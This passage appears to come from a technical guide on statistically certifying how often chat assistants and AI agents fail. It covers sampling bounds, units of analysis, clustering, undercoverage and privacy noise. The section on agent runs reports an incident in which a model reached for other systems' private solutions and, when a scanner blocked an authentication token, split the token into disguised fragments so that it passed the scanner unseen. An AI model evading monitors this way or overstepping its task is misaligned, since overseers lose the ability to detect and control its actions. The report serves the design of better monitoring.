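Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it uses only the range of the outcomes. It must also hold for a log in which half the conversations fail, where the number of failures varies most from sample to sample. The variance of a single outcome is 0.25 in such a log, but about 0.001 in a log where 1 in 1,000 fail. Bernstein's inequality, which Bardenet and Maillard also extend to draws without replacement, uses the variance and removes most of this looseness.

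These inequalities are useful when the grader scores each conversation, such as for severity between 0 and 1, and the auditor wants to bound the average score. An auditor with pass-or-fail labels has no reason to use them, because a computer can calculate the exact bound almost instantly.

### A log half full of copies

Suppose that one company's script sent 5 million of October's conversations, all nearly identical, and that people wrote the other 5 million. A clean sample still gives the same bound of 9,979 failures, even though about 1,500 of the sampled conversations will be near-copies of one another and look like a single piece of evidence.

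If the assistant gets the script's request wrong every time, at least half the log consists of failures, and the chance of drawing 3,000 conversations without a failure is below 1 in 2³⁰⁰⁰. The harder case is a log in which the assistant always handles the script correctly and all the failures, say 10,000, are in conversations that people wrote. The probability of drawing no failures is still just under 5%, because the hypergeometric formula depends only on N, M and n, not on who wrote a conversation or how much it resembles another. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) likewise derives its bounds "with no distributional assumptions being made on the finite population".

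For a claim about the conversations that people wrote, the auditor has checked only about 1,500 separate conversations. A clean sample of that size gives a bound of about 0.2% for that half of the log. But 0.2% of 5 million is 10,000 conversations, which is practically the same number of failures as the bound for the whole log allows. The percentage for the whole log is smaller because half of the log is copies. If the script stopped in November and nothing else changed, the failure rate in this harder case would double.

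Removing duplicates before drawing the sample would change the claim it supports. Suppose the assistant fails on every copy, so that half of October's conversations are failures. With duplicates removed, the copies become a single entry among about 5 million, and a sample of 3,000 will almost certainly miss it. The auditor could then truthfully certify a low failure rate among *distinct* conversations even though half of all conversations failed.

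The formula requires the auditor to draw conversations one at a time. An auditor who draws users and reads everything they wrote needs a different formula.

### What to fix before anyone sees the labels

The calculation assumes that each conversation's outcome was fixed before the draw. If someone looks at the labels and then changes what they refer to, that assumption fails, even if the draw was perfectly random.

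*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies filters that select documents for people to review, for example in a lawsuit. It uses the hypergeometric bound to certify how many relevant documents a filter has left behind. Analysts may build and tune the filter on *design* data however they like, but the paper explicitly requires them to fix the filter and the audit procedure before they look at the *certification* labels. If the filter fails its audit, those labels become design data, and the improved filter needs fresh ones. Even learning only that a filter failed counts as information from the old labels.

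In an audit of a chat assistant, the auditor should settle the system, the failure rule, the grader and the claim before examining the sample. Suppose the October sample contains 30 failures involving 12 medicines. The company adds a warning about those 12 medicines to the system prompt, generates new replies to the same 3,000 conversations, and finds no failures. That result would not justify certifying the repaired assistant at "fewer than 1 in 1,000". The log probably contains around 100,000 failures, and the company designed its repair after seeing only 30 of them. Failures involving other medicines may be as common as before.

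Changing the failure rule after seeing the results has a similar effect. Suppose someone reads the 30 conversations, decides that exceeding the label by less than 10% shouldn't count, and is left with six failures. The new rule may be more sensible, but its author knew which conversations would no longer count as failures. Editing a grader model's instructions until it stops flagging borderline cases creates the same problem, and so does changing the claim. An auditor who discovers that all the failures were in Spanish can't drop Spanish and certify the remaining languages as if that had been the plan.

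The auditor doesn't have to fix the number in the certificate in advance, because it is calculated from the count. An auditor can also study the unlabelled log beforehand, or set aside part of the sample for design. Suppose the auditor draws 4,000 conversations, uses 1,000 of them to settle the rule and test the grader, and leaves the other 3,000 unread until that work is done. Those 3,000 are a simple random sample of the 9,999,000 conversations outside the design set. The auditor calculates a bound on the failures in those 9,999,000 and adds the failures already found among the 1,000.

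### Several claims from one sample

An auditor may want to check ten rules on the same conversations. If each certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. The usual remedy is to allow each certificate only a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate chances (the *union bound*), so it is at most 5%. This holds even if the rules aren't independent, so the auditor can use the same 3,000 conversations for all ten.

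Accounting for all ten rules raises the bound for a clean result on each rule from 0.10% to only 0.18%. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, so the auditor would need about 5,300 conversations, not 30,000, to get back to 0.10% for every rule.

If the targets are fixed in advance, the auditor can avoid even this drawback by putting the claims in order, testing each at the full 5%, and stopping at the first one that doesn't pass. The auditor then issues a false certificate only if the first false claim on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use this standard statistical method for a series of filters, each wider than the last. Once a claim fails, those after it get no certificate, however good their results look.

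### Stopping early

Auditors may want to stop when the answer seems clear, or to keep reading after an unlucky start. This raises the error rate of ordinary confidence intervals. Suppose the log contains 10,000 failures, so that the claim "fewer than 1 in 1,000" is just barely false. The auditor reads 3,000 conversations and certifies the claim if there are no failures. Otherwise, the auditor reads on to 4,750 and certifies if there has been only one failure in total. If there have been more, the auditor reads on to 6,300 and certifies if there have been only two. Each check alone would have an error rate of about 5%, but with all three, the auditor certifies the false claim 9.4% of the time.

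A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It gives an interval after every conversation, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true value, so the auditor can look at any time and stop for any reason. In one example from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, an urn holds 650 green and 350 red balls. After 61 draws, the sequence shows with 95% confidence that most of the balls are green.

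For pass-or-fail outcomes, the auditor can give every possible number of failures in the log a starting weight and update the weights by Bayes' rule after labeling each sampled conversation. At any point, the interval contains the numbers whose starting weight is less than 20 times their current weight. For the true number, the ratio of starting weight to current weight begins at 1, and its expected value after the next draw always equals its present value. A non-negative ratio with these properties has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the interval has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever excluding the true number. This holds for any starting weights the auditor chose before seeing labels, even if they were a poor guess.

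The freedom to stop early loosens the bound. If the auditor starts with equal weights, finding no failures in 3,000 conversations gives an upper bound of 0.37%, compared with 0.10% for the fixed sample. Starting weights that favour rates around or below 1 in 1,000 lower the bound to 0.15%, and reaching 0.10% then takes about 4,750 clean conversations. Applied to October's log, a theorem of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari shows that any valid procedure for ruling out 10,000 or more failures, whatever its stopping rule, requires reading at least 900 conversations on average if it is to pass a failure-free log 95% of the time.

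*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies confidence sequences to company accounts. The auditor estimates what share of the reported money is misstated and stops once the confidence interval is narrow enough. To be completely certain, an auditor would have to check transactions from the largest down until the rest made up less than the permitted error. Random sampling lets the auditor stop much sooner, in exchange for a small chance of being wrong. For each possible misstated share, the method keeps a running bet against that share, and at 95% confidence it rules the share out once the bet has grown to 20 times its original stake. An AI system's guesses about which transactions are wrong can shorten the audit. Poor guesses make it longer, but the confidence level still holds because all the randomness comes from the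 draw.

Some audits that stop early lack this guarantee. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) test whether a classifier treats two groups alike by going through a fixed pool of cases in random order. They model the outcomes as independent for convenience and say that their stopping thresholds carry no exact guarantee. This approach may be good enough for deciding where to investigate further, but it is a weak basis for a certificate when exact methods exist for the same random draw.

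### Why the size of the model doesn't matter

Machine-learning theory has its own guarantees, called *generalization bounds*, which limit how badly a trained model can do on new data, given how well it did on its training sample. These bounds usually include a term for the number or complexity of the models training could have chosen, because with enough candidates, one will do well on the sample by luck.

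Suppose a company wants a filter that blocks the assistant's dangerous replies. It labels n randomly drawn conversations and picks, from a set of H candidate filters, one that misses none of the dangerous replies in the sample. If at least one candidate is perfect, then with probability 1 − δ the chosen filter misses dangerous replies in at most ln(H/δ)/n of all conversations. If the company instead fixed a single filter beforehand and it misses nothing in the sample, the bound is ln(1/δ)/n. With 3,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.10% for the fixed filter and 0.56% for one picked from a million candidates. With no limit on the candidates, the sample proves nothing about the chosen filter, because it could be one that blocks exactly the dangerous replies in the sample and lets every other reply through.

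Nobody used the 3,000 labels to train or choose the assistant, so for the audit it is a single fixed system, and the bound on its failure rate is the same as it would be for a ten-line program. The auditor doesn't need to count the models that training could have produced, or to use the better measures of complexity that theorists have. The assistant may have 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, so training could in principle have produced any of 2 to the power of 128 billion models. Putting that number into the formula would give a "bound" of about 30 million on a failure rate that can't exceed 1.

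The extra term is needed again if the company fine-tunes a model on the audit labels or uses them to choose between versions. The simplest remedy is again a fresh sample. Training on the whole log doesn't require the extra term. Suppose the company trains its next model on all 10 million October conversations, and an auditor then draws 3,000 of them at random and grades the new model's replies. The sampled conversations had no special role in the training, so the bound is valid for the new model's replies to October's conversations, but it may not hold for conversations the model hasn't seen.

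### When the log holds one of many possible replies

Chat assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt could have produced a different reply. The log contains only the reply the user received. The certificate covers the logged replies, which is what an auditor needs to say how many October conversations contained dangerous advice.

A developer may instead want to know how often the assistant would fail if it answered the same prompts again. Each prompt has its own chance of failure, and the developer wants to know the average of these chances. If the software draws new random numbers for every reply, the number of failures in a large log will be close to what this average implies. If the average is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of failures in October's log is 10,000, with a standard deviation of at most 100.

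One reply per prompt is also enough for an exact bound on the assistant's average chance of failure. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari face a similar problem when they test filters on random rewordings of documents. They label one rewording per document, so each result is a hit or a miss, the chance of a miss equals the average miss rate, and the exact formula for independent draws applies. With 300 documents and no misses, the bound is 1.2% at 97.5% confidence. Averaging over several rewordings and using Hoeffding's inequality would add 7.8 percentage points to the observed rate. For 3,000 conversations with no failures, the exact formula gives a bound of 0.10% at 95% confidence.

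Unlike the certificate about the log, a conclusion about the assistant's chance of failing depends on how the software works. Suppose the assistant has a 10% chance of failing on the script's request. If it generates a new reply to each of the 5 million copies, about 500,000 of the replies will be failures. If it generates one reply and reuses it for all the copies, there will be either 5 million failures or none. The certificate is correct about the log in both cases, but when the reply is reused, the log provides very little evidence about the 10% chance.

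An auditor also can't tell from single replies how failures are spread across prompts. An assistant that always fails on 1% of prompts and one that fails 1% of the time on every prompt produce the same failure rate in the log. If users ask for ten replies to each prompt, the first assistant will give at least one bad reply on 1% of prompts and the second on 9.6%. To tell them apart, the auditor has to generate more replies to the sampled prompts, using the same version and settings. In a long conversation, generating more replies gives only a partial answer, because a different early reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

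## Choosing the unit: message, conversation, user or agent run

The October audit counts conversations. An auditor who counted messages or users instead would get a different failure rate from the same log, even with the same rule and a perfect grader. The choice of unit also determines which formula gives a valid interval.

### One log, three failure rates

Suppose a log covers a month of traffic from 100 users. Every conversation contains ten assistant replies, and each reply counts as one message. Five heavy users have 48 conversations each, and for each of them, 20 of those conversations contain two bad replies. The other 95 users have eight conversations each, and 20 of these users each get one bad reply during the month.

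| Unit that fails | Heavy users | Light users | Whole log | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 200 of 2,400 | 20 of 7,600 | 220 of 10,000 | 2.2% |
| Conversation with a bad message | 100 of 240 | 20 of 760 | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |
| User who got a bad message | 5 of 5 | 20 of 95 | 25 of 100 | 25% |

The heavy users received 91% of the bad messages but make up only a fifth of the affected users. If the company fixes their problem, the message rate falls from 2.2% to 0.2%, while the user rate falls only from 25% to 20%. If it fixes the light users' problem instead, the message rate falls only to 2.0%, but the user rate falls to 5%. A company should therefore count messages if it wants to know how much bad advice its assistant gives, while a regulator who wants to know how many people received any should count users.

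An auditor can also get a fourth number by accident, by picking a user at random and then picking one of that user's conversations at random. The chance of finding a failure this way is 4.6%, which is a valid average over users but far below the 12% of conversations that failed. The two figures differ because this method is as likely to pick a light user as a heavy one.

Real use is often this lopsided. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers for emotional cues on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI warned that platform-wide averages may not show use concentrated in such a small group.

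Published rates also differ by unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, but only 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the figures are 0.07% and 0.01%. These figures measure signs in what users write rather than model failures, but failure rates would show the same gap. The user rate also depends on the length of the period. If a user has a 1% chance of encountering a failure each week, independently of other weeks, the chance of encountering at least one over a year is 41%.

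Rates per conversation depend on length in the same way, and they magnify the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of good messages at random, it will flag about 10% of clean ten-message conversations and 40% of clean fifty-message ones. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias in classifiers that mark a conversation as positive when any message in it is. Lengths vary a lot in practice. The 142,808 publicly shared chatbot conversations in *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) averaged 4.6 turns, but the median was only 2. A random sample of messages from such a collection comes disproportionately from the long conversations.

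A report that counts failures in one unit and tests in another can be impossible to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2. Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts five times each, for 1,640 responses, and reported four cases in which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. The four cases are prompts, so 1.2% of prompts failed. But users receive responses, and Anthropic didn't report how many of those were bad. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, between 4 and 20 responses were bad, or 0.2% to 1.2%.

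### Counting an output as often as people saw it

Each message in the small log had one reader, but some outputs have many, such as a generated summary that a search engine shows to everyone who types the same query. *Exposure weighting* counts each item once per view. If item i had vᵢ views, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the exposure-weighted failure rate is Σvᵢyᵢ / Σvᵢ.

Suppose a health website publishes 1,000 generated answers. One recommends a dangerous dose and gets a million views, while the other 999 are correct and get 1,000 views each. The failure rate is 0.1% per answer but 50% per view. To estimate the rate per view, an auditor can sample at random from the record of views instead of the list of answers.

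Social media companies use this measure for harmful posts. Facebook (2019) calls it prevalence and compares it to measuring pollutants in the air. A post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter Facebook's sample than a post seen once, and a post nobody sees cannot enter it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) still includes prevalence, and Pinterest also weights by exposure.

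Exposure weighting suits questions about harm that comes from people seeing the content, such as false medical advice or hateful images. It is a poor guide when one reader is enough to cause the damage, as with instructions for making a weapon. It also would not work for many agents. If an agent deletes a customer's files overnight while nobody is watching, the action has no views and so gets no weight.

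### Ten messages from each of 300 conversations

To estimate the message rate, an auditor could draw 3,000 messages separately from the whole log. Williams and colleagues took a similar approach with ChatGPT traffic. They reported failures per 100,000 assistant turns and calculated error bars as if the turns were independent, which is reasonable because they drew the turns one at a time.

Drawing 300 conversations and grading ten messages in each often takes less time than grading 3,000 messages drawn separately, since a grader who has read the first nine messages in a conversation needs little extra time for the tenth. This is *cluster sampling*, in which the auditor draws groups of units. The 3,000 messages provide less information than 3,000 separate draws would, because messages in the same conversation tend to pass or fail together.

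The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures how alike they are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between conversations. Suppose each message has variance σ² and any two messages in a conversation have covariance ρσ². The variance of the sum of m messages is then mσ² plus m(m − 1)ρσ², one term for each ordered pair. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

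Independent messages would give σ²/m, so clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The survey statistician Leslie Kish named this factor the *design effect* in 1965. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3 it is 3.7, so the 3,000 messages give as much information as about 3,000/3.7 ≈ 810 independent draws, and the interval is 1.9 times as wide as the one from the simple formula. Each additional message graded per conversation adds less precision. At ρ = 0.3, even an endlessly long conversation would count as only 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 independent messages, so 300 conversations could not give more precision than 1,000 independent draws.

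A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each prompt and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. The effect of clustering varies greatly between datasets. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for clustering, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted error was three times as large, which means a design effect of about nine. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger.

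### An interval from whole conversations

The auditor can calculate an interval without knowing ρ. Using Miller's formula, adapted to messages, the auditor subtracts the overall failure rate from each message's outcome, adds up the differences within each conversation, squares each conversation's sum, and adds the squares. The standard error is the square root of that total, divided by the number of messages.

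Suppose the auditor finds 30 bad messages among the 3,000, a rate of 1%, and they come from six conversations with five each. The differences add up to 4.9 in each of those six conversations and −0.1 in each clean one. The squares of these sums total 147, so the standard error is √147/3,000, or 0.40 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.8%. Treating the messages as separate draws would have given 0.6% to 1.4%.

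This calculation allows some conversations to be more uniform than others. A mixed model, a common alternative, assumes a single value for the variation between clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing the two to check that assumption.

The number of clusters matters more than the number of messages. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated a classifier that labelled about 90% of texts correctly, with a correlation near 0.1 within each person's texts. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, one standard interval, adjusted for the effective sample size, contained the true rate in 93.0% of simulations. Widening the interval to account for having only 20 people raised this to 94.7%. A bootstrap, which redraws people from the sample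 to see how much the estimate changes, reached only 91.7% when it kept each person's texts together. Redrawing the texts within each person as well raised the figure to 94.7%.

We can't learn much from these simulations about failures as rare as 1 in 1,000. If the auditor finds no failures, Miller's formula gives an interval of zero width, as the textbook formula does. Putting the effective sample size of 810 into the exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.37%, but Kaur warns against this because the exact formula applies only to a whole number of independent trials. Kaur suggests modeling the dependence instead. When the sample has no failures, however, any such model has to assume a value for ρ, because the sample contains no information about how failures cluster.

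The safe method is to apply the exact formula to conversations. Suppose every conversation in the log has ten messages, and the auditor grades every message in 300 randomly drawn conversations and finds no failures. With 95% confidence, at most 1.0% of the conversations contain a failure, and because all conversations are equally long, at most 1.0% of the messages are failures. This bound is ten times the one from 3,000 separately drawn messages, but it holds for any ρ. If lengths vary, the bound still holds for conversations but not for messages, because a few very long conversations could contain a large share of the log's messages.

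The same reasoning applies to users. In the earlier example of 30 users with 100 near-identical conversations each, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 100, so the 3,000 conversations give only as much information as 30 independent ones.

### When no single step is the failure

An agent's work is harder to divide into units. According to Williams and colleagues, a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as reading a file or sending a network request. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a run in which a model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had to solve. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran, so the full token never appeared in what the scanner checked. OpenAI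 concluded that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not, and it built a monitor that follows the whole run.

An auditor who samples individual steps will miss failures that arise only from a combination of steps. Suppose a run has 200 steps, and two of them break a rule together but not separately. A grader who sees one step at a time will pass both, so the measured failure rate will be zero even if the auditor grades every step in the log. Showing the grader ten random steps from the run hardly helps, because the chance that they include both is about 1 in 440.

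The natural unit for an agent is the whole run, with the grader reading its full record. If that is too much to read, the auditor can draw a step at random and show the grader everything that came before it, so that the grader can recognise a step that completes a forbidden sequence. This gives a failure rate per step, and it still misses failures in which the agent doesn't do something it should have done.

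The auditor also has to define where a run begins and ends. If an agent starts helper agents and the log stores each helper's work as a separate run, two helpers could each handle half of a token and both runs would pass. It makes sense to count everything that follows from one user request as one run, and to set a rule for runs that cross midnight on the last day of the month.

Kaur makes a related point about people who attack a model to test it. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the answer to the last, has carried out one trial. A second trial has to start again from the beginning.

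The failure rate per run depends on how long the runs are. If an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing at each step, independently of other steps, about 0.5% of its 50-step runs will contain a failure, compared with 39% of its 5,000-step runs. A new version that takes on longer tasks can have a much higher failure rate per run even if it is no more likely to fail at each step, so an audit should report run lengths along with the failure rate.

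### Every k-th record

*Systematic sampling* means picking a random starting point among the first k records and then taking every k-th record. Each record has a 1-in-k chance of selection. If the log is in time order, this spreads the sample evenly over the month, which often gives a more precise estimate than a simple random sample.

Systematic sampling, which takes every kth run, can give a badly wrong estimate when the traffic has a cycle that matches the step. Suppose a company's agent starts one run every minute, or 1,440 a day, and all the runs between 2 and 3 a.m. fail because of a nightly backup. The true failure rate is 60 in 1,440, or 4.2%. An auditor takes every 144th run for 31 days, which gives 310 runs. Because 144 divides 1,440 exactly, the sample contains runs from the same ten times each day. For 60 of the 144 possible starting points, one of those times falls during the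 backup, and the sample has a failure rate of 10%. For the other 84, the sample contains no failures.

The estimate is still unbiased, since 60/144 of 10% is 4.2%. But 58% of the possible samples contain no failures, and an auditor who analysed one of these as a simple random sample would report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

A systematic sample is a cluster sample with only one cluster, like the earlier coin toss between odd- and even-numbered conversations. Here the log divides into 144 groups of 310 runs, and the auditor draws one group. If the logging software allows only regular steps, the auditor can use a larger step with several random starting points, treat each group as one cluster, and calculate the confidence interval from the differences between groups. Ten starting points with a step of 1,440 would again give 310 runs, but those runs would come from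 ten random minutes of the day, and the interval would have to be calculated from ten clusters.

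## Conversations that cannot be drawn: privacy, opt-outs and deletion

The formulas so far assume that the auditor's list contains the whole population. Privacy rules often shorten that list. Some users don't let the company reuse their chats, some delete them, and many business contracts bar outsiders from the data. The result is *undercoverage*, which means that some conversations have no chance of selection, like people without a telephone in a telephone survey. A random sample of the remaining conversations contains no information about the missing ones.

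### The traffic missing from OpenAI's study

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They excluded Temporary Chats, users who hadn't allowed the use of their data, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies' software calls the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, but only because their software couldn't process them. They describe their estimates as "most representative of this filtered slice of production traffic".

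These exclusions would remove many relevant conversations from an audit of the rule about medicine doses. The sample could not include a patient who uploads a photo of a prescription label, a pharmacy's chatbot that runs on the API, or a hospital with an Enterprise account. The effect on the measured failure rate is hard to predict. An uploaded label gives the assistant the correct limit, which should make failures rarer in those conversations, but someone who opts out because of a serious illness may ask harder questions than most.

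For a separate experiment on coding agents, the researchers did use employees' Codex traffic. They drew about 120,000 runs uniformly at random from those for which they had the full state of the code, so runs without it had no chance of being selected.

A list can also change while the assistant stays the same. Suppose 70% of traffic comes from users who allow its use, with a failure rate of 0.5%, and the other 30% has a failure rate of 1.5%. If a new default setting brings half of that 30% onto the list, the measured rate rises from 0.5% to about 0.68%. Williams and colleagues name privacy updates among the changes that could make past traffic a poor match for future traffic.

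### How wrong the rate could be

Let c be the share of traffic that the auditor can draw from, r its failure rate, and m the unknown failure rate of the rest. The overall rate is

c·r + (1 − c)·m.

Without further information, m, the rate among conversations that cannot be drawn, could be anything from 0 to 1. If the share that can be drawn, c, is 70% and the rate among them, r, is 0.5%, those conversations contribute 0.35 percentage points to the overall rate, and the missing ones contribute between 0 and 30. The overall rate therefore lies between 0.35% and 30.35%.

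Sampling error is small compared with this gap. If the auditor finds 15 failures in a sample of 3,000, the 95% interval for r runs from about 0.28% to 0.82%, and the range for the overall rate widens only to between 0.20% and 30.58%. Reading every available conversation would still leave a range 30 percentage points wide, because the unavailable conversations alone contribute a width of 1 − c.

Certifying "fewer than 1 in 1,000" for all traffic is therefore very hard. The claim allows at most 9,999 failures in October's log, and a clean sample of 3,000 cannot rule out as many as 9,979. If even 21 conversations were missing from the list, the auditor could not make the claim without assuming something about them.

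The economist Charles Manski has long urged researchers to report such worst-case bounds before adding assumptions, so readers can see how much each assumption contributes. For the example with 70% coverage, the results might be as follows.

| Assumption about the missing 30% | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35% to 30.35% |
| At most 5% of the conversations mention a medicine | 0.35% to 1.85% |
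| Its failure rate is between a third and three times that of the rest | 0.40% to 0.80% |
| Each topic fails as often as in the rest, but 30% of conversations are medical instead of 10% | 0.74% |
| It fails exactly as often as the rest | 0.50% |

The 5% figure depends on the rule, because a conversation that never mentions a medicine can't recommend too much of one. The company would need software to count such mentions in traffic that nobody is allowed to read. The bound holds only if the software misses none, and it could miss a phrase like "the white pills from my doctor".

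The factor of three is a judgement. An auditor might base it on how much failure rates differ between groups in the log, such as languages or countries, but the failure rate for people who opt out could differ by more than that.

The fourth assumption is the topic adjustment from the earlier medical example. Suppose that 4.1% of medical conversations and 0.1% of the others are failures. The drawable part, where 10% of conversations are medical, then has a failure rate of 0.5%, and the missing part, where 30% are medical, has a rate of 1.3%. This calculation requires the true mix of topics in the missing part, and it assumes that a medical conversation is equally likely to fail whether or not its user opted out. The result will be wrong if, for example, people with rarer conditions opt out more often.

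Each of these assumptions is a model of the missing conversations, and the auditor can't use the random draw to test any of them. The auditor can still give a design-based certificate for the 70% and report the rest separately.

### What safer reading costs the audit

A company can make more of its traffic available by reducing what an auditor learns about users. The usual first step is to remove names, addresses and other identifiers, as OpenAI did before its study. This can also remove information the grader needs. For example, software that deletes names may delete "Yasmin" where it refers to the contraceptive pill. Removing ages, which can help identify people, may leave the grader unable to tell whether a dose is safe, because a safe dose for an adult may be too much for a child.

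Suppose the grader finds 30 failures in the sample of 3,000 but can't judge another 120 conversations because of deletions. The sample's failure rate could be anything from 1% to 5%. The company can avoid some of this uncertainty by replacing each name with a label for its type, such as "medicine" or "person", or by showing the original to a grader model and only the edited version to a human.

Having people read users' conversations is itself a privacy problem. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

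Anthropic built a system called Clio to study conversations with its model Claude without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see the groups and their sizes.

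Clio works well for studying what people use an assistant for, and an auditor could use its output to estimate the mix of topics in traffic that humans may not read. It works much less well for measuring rare failures. Ten dangerous replies among 10 million conversations may never form a group large enough to keep, and a summary such as "advice about a painkiller" doesn't include the dose. The auditor also can't reread a conversation to check the model's judgment.

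Deleting data early protects users' privacy, but it also keeps auditors from sampling that data. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies shouldn't keep data longer than they need it. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days, an audit of October's conversations that starts in December has nothing to sample. If the company deletes only some users' conversations, the audit covers only the users whose conversations remain.

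The company can reconcile early deletion with an audit by drawing the sample as the traffic arrives. When a conversation ends, its software keeps a copy with probability 3 in 10,000 and lets the original expire as usual. Over October this would collect about 3,000 conversations, usually within 110 of that number, and they would be a simple random sample whatever their exact number. The company would keep 99.97% of conversations no longer than before. It still has to decide whether to delete its copy when a user deletes a sampled conversation. Keeping the copy would override the user's choice, while deleting it would leave a gap in the sample, although the auditor could count such gaps.

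Encryption could make the whole log unreadable to auditors. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI announced plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that even OpenAI couldn't read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and a small team would see only serious cases. Auditors could still draw conversations at random, but they would depend on what the automated systems report.

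### Adding noise to the published rate

A published count can reveal something about one person even if the company publishes no conversations. Suppose a company reports four failures among 51 sampled conversations in Welsh. Someone who already knows the outcomes of 50 of them can work out whether the last one was a failure.

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn this way. A publishing procedure satisfies it with parameter ε if altering any one conversation changes the probability of every possible published result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1 the maximum factor is about 2.7, and smaller values of ε give stronger protection.

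The company can meet this standard by adding random noise to the count of failures. Changing one conversation changes the count by at most 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. About 95% of the values from this distribution lie within 3/ε of zero. If the auditor finds 30 failures in 3,000 conversations and ε is 1, the published count will usually be between 27 and 33, or a rate of 0.9% to 1.1%. Sampling error alone gives a wider interval, from 0.68% to 1.42%.

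The noise matters more when failures are rare. Suppose the published count is zero. The true count could be higher, but there is only a 1% chance that the noise lowered it by more than 3.9. A reader who allows 1% for this error and 4% for sampling error must allow for up to three failures in the sample. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.27%, compared with 0.10% for a sample known to contain no failures. Drawing more conversations helps, because the noise in the count does not grow with the sample.

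Publishing more results also requires more noise. If the auditor reports on ten rules and wants ε = 1 for all of them together, the simplest method gives each count ε = 0.1, and the noise grows to about 30 conversations either way. Protecting whole users requires still more noise, because one user may have many conversations in the sample. If the company caps each user at 20, the noise for a single count at ε = 1 is about 60 conversations either way, or two percentage points. Conversations above the cap drop out, so the audit underrepresents heavy users.

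Random sampling can reduce the noise the company needs to add, provided that nobody outside knows which conversations are in the sample. For a simple random sample of a fraction q of the log, a procedure with parameter ε within the sample has parameter ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) for the whole log. October's sample has q = 0.0003, so ε = 1 within the sample becomes about 0.0005 for the whole log. If someone learns that a particular conversation was in the sample, that conversation has only the protection of the original ε = 1 against them.

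Bun, Drechsler and colleagues (2022) showed in *Controlling Privacy Loss in Sampling Schemes* that not every sampling design provides this benefit. With cluster sampling, it largely disappears unless the clusters are small. For example, if the auditor draws whole users and one is a company with thousands of similar conversations, the published count may reveal that the company was in the sample, and keeping the draw secret then no longer protects any of its conversations.

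For stratified sampling, the result depends on how the auditor chose each group's sample size. If the sizes are fixed in advance, each group's protection depends on its own sampling fraction. Drawing 2,500 of October's 5,000 Welsh conversations lowers the parameter only from 1 to 0.62, which is far less protection than the 0.0005 for the simple random sample. Small groups therefore benefit least, although they are often the easiest to identify.

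Sample sizes that depend on the sensitive data can make privacy worse than with no sampling. A common rule draws more conversations from groups whose outcomes vary more. If a group has no failures, changing one conversation to a failure may cause the rule to draw many more from that group, so a single conversation affects much of the sample. Lin, Bun and colleagues (2023) developed confidence intervals for proportions from stratified samples that account for both sampling error and the noise added to protect privacy, and tried them on 1940 US census data.

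### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

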